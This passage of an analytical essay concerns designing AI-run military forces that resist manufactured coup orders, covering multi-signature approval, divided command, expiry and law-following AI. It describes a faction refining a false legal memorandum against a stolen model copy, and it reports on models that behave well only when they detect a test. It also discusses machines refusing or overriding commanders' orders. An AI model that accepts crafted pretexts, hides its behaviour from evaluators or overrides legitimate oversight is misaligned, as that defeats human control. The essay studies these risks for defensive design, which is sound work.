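| Gives way to a persuasive argument | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Gives way to bribes, threats or ambition | No | No close equivalent | Yes |

An AI force may be easier to misuse if a false legal argument can persuade it and a faction can test that argument beforehand. A general who wants to talk his officers into a coup has to persuade people who can argue back, consult a lawyer or report him, and an argument that wins over one colonel may annoy the next. A faction with a copy of the model could revise a legal memorandum until it worked on that copy, then send it to every unit. Copies of a model vary from run to run, so a few units might still refuse, but the faction could estimate how many by running the same memorandum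 many times first.

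## Designing authority conditions that are harder to exploit

Designers can make a manufactured trigger less useful by requiring several people to confirm an order, dividing the force among commanders or developers, or letting authority lapse unless somebody renews it. They can also have the force consider whether an order is legitimate as well as whether its paperwork is complete. Each of these defences makes the force harder for a lawful government to use, and a faction could use several of them to disable the force.

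### Several confirmers

Under the specimen rule, one valid credential is enough. Designers could instead give keys to five officials whom the president does not control, perhaps the chief justice, the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition, the state auditor and a governor chosen by the provinces. The force would deploy inside the country only if at least three approved. Engineers call this k-of-n approval, because any *k* of the *n* key-holders can approve a deployment.

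Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faction has captured each confirmer with probability 0.2, and that each capture is independent of the others. The chance that it holds at least three of the five is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6 per cent, against 20 per cent if the force relied on a single confirmer. Now suppose that each honest confirmer is unreachable with probability 0.1, because she is ill or on a flight. If nobody is captured, a 3-of-5 rule then blocks a genuine order about 1 per cent of the time, and a 5-of-5 rule about 41 per cent of the time.

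| Approvals required | Faction can approve a false order | Absent confirmers block a genuine order | Absent or captured confirmers block a genuine order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 43% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 81% |

The last column covers a faction that wants to keep the machines in barracks. Its captured confirmers refuse to sign, so each confirmer fails to approve with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Under a 5-of-5 rule, this faction could stop a lawful government from deploying the machines four times out of five, although that rule looks like the safest in the table if this faction is ignored.

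A captured confirmer can also sign for both sides. In a dispute over who is president, two honest confirmers might approve one claimant's order and two the other's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a fifth who signed both would make both orders valid. Any two groups of *k* people chosen from *n* share at least 2*k* − *n* members, which is one person under a 3-of-5 rule and three under a 4-of-5 rule. Requiring four approvals would therefore prevent contradictory valid orders unless at least three confirmers signed both. Computer scientists use the same overlap count to keep a network of machines consistent when some are faulty or hacked.

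All of these figures assume that the faction has to capture each confirmer separately. If it could capture all five at once by gaining the power to appoint them, the chance of a false approval would be 20 per cent whether the rule required one signature or five. The extra signatures would still make legitimate orders harder to confirm in an emergency, because five loyal appointees are as hard to reach as five independent officials. If a single event would give the faction three of the five, a 3-of-5 rule is no better than one confirmer. If a single event would give it two and it has to capture the other three separately, the chance of a false approval under that rule is about 10 per cent.

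Something like this happened in March 2022 to Ronin, a network that held players' money for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from a majority of key-holders, five of nine. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine and could sign for a fifth because nobody had cancelled an old permission granted during a busy period. Hackers who broke into Sky Mavis therefore had all five signatures, and they took more than $600 million. The company noticed six days later, when a customer couldn't withdraw funds.

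Confirmers are more likely to be independent if they reach office by different routes and in different years. Designers could also delay changes to the list of confirmers until after the next general election, so that a faction could not replace them all in one evening. This delay would have kept El Salvador's five removed magistrates on the list until 2024. It would also have kept the Argentine judges whom Kirchner drove out, though many Argentines welcomed their departure.

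Each confirmer could also carry a duress code, a second key that seems to work normally but warns the force that someone is coercing her. This would help if someone threatened a judge, but not if the judge shared the faction's aims. Such a judge could also use the code to block a legitimate order by falsely signaling coercion.

Confirmation also takes time. In the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, a targeting system running Claude helped produce targets faster than people could properly examine them. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armies can't keep their present standard of human oversight at that speed, and should redesign it and agree now which judgements people must still make. Collecting five signatures would take far too long when intercepting a missile. Sending armed machines into one's own capital is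 rarely so urgent, so the requirement could apply only to those deployments, although even an hour's delay would be long for a government facing a real coup.

### Dividing command

Forethought recommends, among other measures, that governments prevent any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It is hard to decide how much is enough. In the model of 20 units in which a faction needs 15, if four officials commanded five units each, a coup would take three of them. But if five units can take the capital while the rest stay in barracks, any one of the four could do it. Each official could then command at most four units, which would require at least five commanders and a joint order for any operation using more than four units.

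Divided command protects better against a disloyal minister than against a president who can dismiss ministers and, like Yoon, appoint the generals. To offer much protection against such a president, the division has to include someone the president cannot remove, and a judge is an obvious candidate.

A judge could have either a veto or a power of approval. A faction gains by detaining a judge with a veto, because the force goes ahead unless she objects, but it gains nothing by detaining one whose approval the force must wait for, unless it wants the force to stay put. The specimen rule's fourth clause is a veto, so Tunisia's empty Constitutional Court would have satisfied it. American surveillance law compromises by letting the attorney general authorise wiretapping at once in an emergency, but he has to apply to a special court within seven days, and the wiretapping stops if the court refuses.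 For a military deployment the period would need to be much shorter, since a plot may be over in a weekend.

Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing their armed forces, for example by keeping a presidential guard or a militia with a separate chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that coups fail more often where such rival forces exist, but that creating a new one can provoke a coup by officers who resent it. Rival forces can also end up fighting each other. Machines have no regimental pride, so resentment may matter less with them, but units that obey different officials could still fight if they receive opposite orders.

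### Models from several developers

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, partly so that a disloyal insider at one company could corrupt only part of the force. Using several providers would also reduce the risk of correlated failure, in which copies of one model all accept the same false order. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes a related point about human commanders, arguing that shared models gradually reduce the variety of thought that helps people notice what the models have missed.

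Suppose four developers each supply five of the 20 units, units from the same developer make the same decision, and the four developers' models decide independently. A faction that needs 15 units then has to deceive three of the four models.

| Chance that one model accepts | One developer, 15 units needed | Four developers, 15 units needed | Four developers, 5 units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 8% | 76% |
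| 60% | 60% | 48% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Using four developers instead of one helps a good deal against a weak forgery but hardly at all against a strong one. It is worse if the faction needs only a quarter of the force, because the faction can pick whichever model is easiest to fool. The real benefit is probably smaller than the table shows, because forecasting models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

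The larger problem is that the models would read the same records. If an official enters a captured court's ruling in the national register, even four excellent, independent models will all find that ruling. Using models from different developers protects against software faults, but most of the historical cases were faults in the institutions.

Armies also have practical reasons to prefer one system. Developments Today's *The Military's AI Alignment Problem* describes incompatible tools and different versions of the same models across the American defence department's commands, and an effort to bring them to a common baseline. A department with that problem may be reluctant to buy four kinds of robot soldier. More suppliers also mean more engineers with access to the software, and so more people a faction could recruit.

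### Automatic expiry

Software can enforce deadlines reliably, so an order, a state of emergency or a commander's recognition could lapse after a fixed time unless someone other than its issuer renewed it. The machines would then stand down without anyone having to refuse an order. Expiry would not stop a plotter from acting before the first deadline, but he would have to keep obtaining approval, and each renewal would give a frightened legislature another chance to refuse.

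How well a renewal requirement works depends on who votes on renewal. If a legislature had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing each month, an emergency would survive 12 renewals only 28 per cent of the time. El Salvador's constitution limits a state of exception to 30 days. The Assembly declared one in March 2022 after a wave of gang killings and has extended it every month for years. It has done so because the president's party controls it, so the monthly votes were never independent of each other.

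Expiry can also cut a lawful government off from its force. In December 2018 more than 30 million customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for about a day because a certificate in its supplier's software had expired. A force whose authority expired during a flood or an invasion could stop in the same way, and a faction might cause this by keeping legislators from meeting before the deadline. It might also tamper with the force's clock, since machines that take the time from satellite signals will accept a false date from a convincing fake signal. The force would therefore need clocks of its own.

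### Stand-down

When two people claim command, or a court's order contradicts the president's, the cautious default seems to be a stand-down. The force would take no new action against people inside the country until somebody settles who has authority, so it would not shoot anyone on behalf of the wrong president.

Spain's attempted coup of 1981 is a favorable case for this default. On 23 February, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards seized the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister, with the cabinet inside. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the other regional commanders and condemned the coup on television in the early hours, and nearly all of them kept their troops in barracks. Tejero surrendered on 24 February, because the coup needed other regions to join and their commanders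 did nothing.

Other plotters only need the AI force to stay out of the way. In Honduras in 2009, soldiers had already flown Zelaya to Costa Rica by the time there were two rival presidents. If an AI force had stood down at that moment, it would have left the country to Micheletti and the human army that supported him. As Davidson points out, a plotter with a tenth of the forces can win if the rest default to inaction. Inaction favours whoever already holds the capital, so a faction that knows the force will stand down when authority is disputed can seize what it needs with a few human units, then create a legal dispute that stops everyone else from acting.

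A faction might easily create a dispute that stops the force. If each of the five confirmers had an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured and any one of them could order a stand-down, the faction would be able to stop the force 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Requiring three confirmers to agree would reduce this to 6 per cent, but would also prevent a lone honest judge from stopping the force. Designers have to decide which of these risks worries them more, and their choice may depend on whether the country's presidents or its colonels are more likely to overreach.

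It is also unclear what a force already on the streets should do. "No new action" could mean that machines surrounding parliament stay there, which is what the plotters in Berlin would have wanted from the guard battalion in 1944. If the machines withdrew, they would leave the building to whichever armed group arrived next. A third option is for the machines to protect parliament and the courts against anyone carrying weapons, regardless of who that person claimed to be acting for. They would then need a way to identify who may enter. The police in Seoul shut out lawmakers along with everybody else, and a machine that let in only lawmakers would depend on a register of members that somebody could alter.

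Lawful governments can limit the damage by keeping some human units that can act while the machines are frozen. This means relying again on officers' judgement during the few hours when it matters most, with the same strengths and faults it had in Seoul and Ankara.

### Law-following AI and the spirit of the law

None of the defences so far would have the force consider what a document means, but legal scholars have proposed that AI systems do this routinely. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, argues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law on his employer's instructions is still responsible for it. The paper calls a system without this limit an "AI henchman". For government uses, it favours checks before deployment, including certification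 that a system follows the law well enough, because lawsuits come too late and officials are often immune from them. It also suggests that the law could treat acts an AI system brings about illegally as void, though this would do little to help a parliament that had already been dissolved.

Whether such a system would resist a manufactured trigger depends on how it interprets the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that designers have to choose a jurisdiction, the relevant areas of law, how certain compliance has to be, how to enforce it, and a method of interpretation. A textualist system follows the words of a statute, while a purposivist one interprets it according to its purpose and could refuse a proclamation that cited the right article in order to cancel an election. Kolt and colleagues doubt that present AI systems can make the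 moral judgements that purposive reading requires, but they expect improvement. They also describe following the law as a minimum standard of good behaviour that other safeguards have to supplement.

Their definition limits the rules AI systems should follow to those made through "legitimate institutions and processes", a test that a captured court would fail. A force built on that definition would have to decide when a captured court had stopped being legitimate, as it would under the good-faith test.

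Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the proposal fails technically whether the AI follows the letter of the law or its spirit. A system that optimises for the letter will look for the nearest action that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose. A system that follows the spirit has to work out the moral purpose behind each rule, which "collapses back into value alignment", the harder problem that law was meant to replace. Capable models have also sometimes behaved well in tests because they recognised the tests. Hernandez Delgado fears that agents may simulate lawful behaviour when checked and drop it later, and proposes benchmarks that compare their behaviour with and without checks, along with continued monitoring after deployment.

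Simulated compliance is a serious danger in an army because no exercise can fully reproduce the night of a coup. The claim about the spirit of the law seems too strong, since working out why a constitution limits emergency rule to 60 days is a much narrower task than working out what humanity values, and the drafters' debates often record the purpose. The judges in *Gregory v. Helvering* looked for the purpose of a tax exemption without needing a general theory of what is good. Still, the answer would have been clearer in El Salvador than in Madagascar.

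### Values against illegitimate power

A developer could instead train a model to care about how people gain power, regardless of local law. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. According to a University of Oxford commentary, it combines hard constraints, which rule out certain actions entirely, with considerations to weigh in other cases. One of the constitution's aims, quoted in Briefly's *How much control should the US government have over AI*, is to avoid a takeover by people who "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power".

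One hard constraint forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic explains that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether those gaining power are using a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

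These questions help an AI judge whether formally valid authority is legitimate, which the specimen rule can't do. The midnight replacement of the Salvadoran magistrates does badly on fairness and accountability, even though 64 deputies voted for it. Anthropic also tells Claude to suspect manipulation if it finds itself persuaded to help someone gain outsized power. If that training holds, it directly counters a faction that has refined its legal memorandum by testing it on a stolen copy of the model.

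A convincing pretext would still cause trouble, because Anthropic means the hard constraints for flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing the forbidden thing. A president who stages an attack is trying to keep the case from looking flagrant. Claude would then have to weigh an apparent emergency against its doubts, using evidence the president chose to supply.

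The constitution may also not cover the machines in question. Anthropic says it wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) cites this passage and suggests that military buyers should worry less about a supplier's terms of use than about the judgement trained into its models. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that, according to Anthropic's complaint against the Pentagon, some of its civilian usage limits don't apply to military work, where the model is "less prone to refuse". This doesn't mean that Anthropic has removed the constraint on seizing power from any model, but a public document about a general-purpose assistant is poor evidence of how a military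 model would behave.

A supplier also has limited control over an AI system after delivering it. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officers asked Claude for advice on targets in Iran only hours after the president had blacklisted its maker, Anthropic.

### Rules written for military AI

Theo Lipsky, an American army officer who teaches at West Point, argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that neither a civilian company's values nor an ordinary chain of command is enough. Lebanon24 gives a detailed summary in Arabic. He describes a double alignment problem, in which a democracy has to keep its army loyal to the constitution and now also has to keep the army's AI systems loyal to human purposes. Lipsky compares the American constitution with Claude's and finds that Anthropic's document is rich in values and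 principles but lacks strict rules and a division of powers, which tell people who may decide what.

Lipsky offers the defence department two options. It could write operating instructions that reflect the constitution, the law and military policy, and build them into the systems it uses. Or it could work with AI companies on a behavioural framework for military systems and use it to train models. He considers the second option more ambitious because it would shape the model from the start instead of adding instructions to one trained for other work.

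Operating instructions are easier to read, test and correct than trained dispositions, but they are also easier to replace. A minister could issue new ones in an afternoon, while retraining takes longer and involves more people, some of whom might object. However, because nobody can read a trained disposition directly, a faction that influenced the training might leave less for an inspector to find.

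Lipsky also suggests an overseer outside the army, either a select committee of Congress or a commission drawn from several agencies. This would resemble the arrangement Congress made for nuclear weapons in 1946, when, after debating whether soldiers or civilians should control them, it created a civilian commission and a congressional committee to watch over it. The AI overseer's mandate would be temporary so that it did not become a permanent institution with interests of its own. Lipsky recognizes that civilian officials might also misuse military AI. A legislative committee gives some protection against a president, but less when the president's party controls the legislature.

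| Approach | Who writes the limits | What it could catch | Where a faction would push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Legislatures and courts | An order that breaks the law or, read for purpose, defeats it | Change the law, or capture the court that interprets it |
| Values against illegitimate power | The developer | A lawful-looking seizure of power | Get an exempt model, or hide the purpose |
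| Military behavioural framework | The armed forces and developers, under some oversight | Orders outside the chain of command or the constitution | Rewrite the framework or tame the overseer |

The three could work together, with training giving a model a general reluctance to help with seizures of power, a framework specifying who holds which office and what each may order, and the law covering the rest. They could also conflict, so a force would need to know which takes precedence. Forethought's scenario of robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state illustrates what could happen if the precedence is left unsettled.

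### Who the force answers to

An AI force that can decide that a court is no longer a real court, or that a president's emergency is a pretext, is an unelected political actor with more weapons than any party. Its judgments come from the people who trained it, so in a constitutional crisis the country would be governed partly by choices that a few engineers and lawyers made years before.

Critics with quite different views raise this objection. Small Wars Journal cites legal scholars who call the present American arrangement "regulation by contract", because procurement officers and companies settle in private what legislators should settle in public. The rules for war can then depend on one company's board and its founder's conscience. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, treats a supplier's limits on lawful military use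 as a usurpation of sovereign authority, arguing that the constitution, statutes and the chain of command already constrain the armed forces.

People make the same complaint about human soldiers. A War on the Rocks article about possible orders to invade Greenland accepts that soldiers may lawfully refuse illegal orders but argues that Congress should do its job instead of relying on the ranks to stop a president. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver 2026) describes a professional code that requires officers to obey lawful orders, so that civilians control the army, and to disobey unethical ones, so that civilians can't misuse it. An officer can't satisfy both demands when an order is lawful but unethical, and a machine trained to follow the same code would face the same contradiction.

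The usual reply, which is correct, is that literal rules also decide the outcome. A force told to obey the highest court would have backed Bukele's magistrates and Madagascar's colonel, and whoever chose that rule would have chosen those results, knowingly or not. Davidson made much the same point about automating any army. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of force are equally political, because citizens can read a literal rule beforehand, argue about it and vote for people who promise to change it, which they can't do with a judgement the force will make during a crisis.

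Designers could let the force use its own judgement only to refuse orders. It could decline to surround a parliament but never decide on its own to defend one. In El Salvador, such a force could not have risen against the president under Article 88. It would still have political power, because a refusal lets someone else prevail, as it would have in Honduras. But a mistaken refusal seems easier to recover from than a mistaken attack. Legislators could also debate and vote on the text from which the model learns its idea of legitimacy. The force would then answer to legislators as well as its designers, although the ruling party would have the most votes.

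### Weapons that refuse

Many soldiers and officials would call this discussion academic because no army will buy a weapon that might refuse an order. The American defence department's demand for "any lawful use" terms suggests the same. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of an American intelligence agency, calls for far more rigorous testing of general-purpose models for each mission, and favours giving the work itself to specialised agents or plain functions "that only do what you ask". Commanders have good reasons to want weapons that obey. They have to plan on their weapons working, and an enemy who discovered what makes the weapons refuse would try to trigger a refusal in battle.

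Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that the law of war already obliges commanders to take all feasible precautions before an attack, and that this duty will come to include using AI systems that question orders and respecting their refusals. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which several independent systems would each check one thing about an order. One might keep verifying the target while another looks for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge or fear. They test the idea on an order to launch nuclear weapons. They would even have the machine reject an order that complies with the law of war if it detected human error behind it, which goes further than most proponents of lawful AI would.

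They compare a refusing machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's mistake and which nobody resents. They acknowledge in a note that such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. On each of two flights, it relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The crashes support their demand for several independent checks, but also show why a commander might want an off switch, which a plotter would want too.

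Some armies give human soldiers a broad right to refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard contrast the narrow American duty to refuse with German law, which requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. In 2005 a German court upheld a major's refusal to keep working on military software that he feared might support the war in Iraq, and the army continued to function. The legal scholar Ellen Nohle, quoted in Global Military Justice Reform's *Reforming military obedience* (2026), argues that a broader right to refuse would not weaken a country's defences, because soldiers fight mostly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and people tend to obey too much even when no law requires it. That reasoning does not apply to machines, which have no comrades. How often a machine refuses depends on its training, and developers could easily train it to refuse too often or too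 rarely.

Limiting refusals to operations inside the country would address much of the military objection. A force that followed any lawful order against a foreign army, but required three signatures before entering its own capital, would lose little on the battlefield. Commanders might accept this more readily than general permission to refuse.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are also a precedent for weapons that the person holding them can't use without authorization. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that neither a rogue officer nor an ally could use the weapons without authority from Washington. The locks check a code but don't evaluate the order. Some officers still disliked them, fearing they would prevent a launch in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force later set the codes on its Minuteman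 missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The air force has denied it. If Blair was right, the missiles had the locks that the policy required, but their crews already knew the code.
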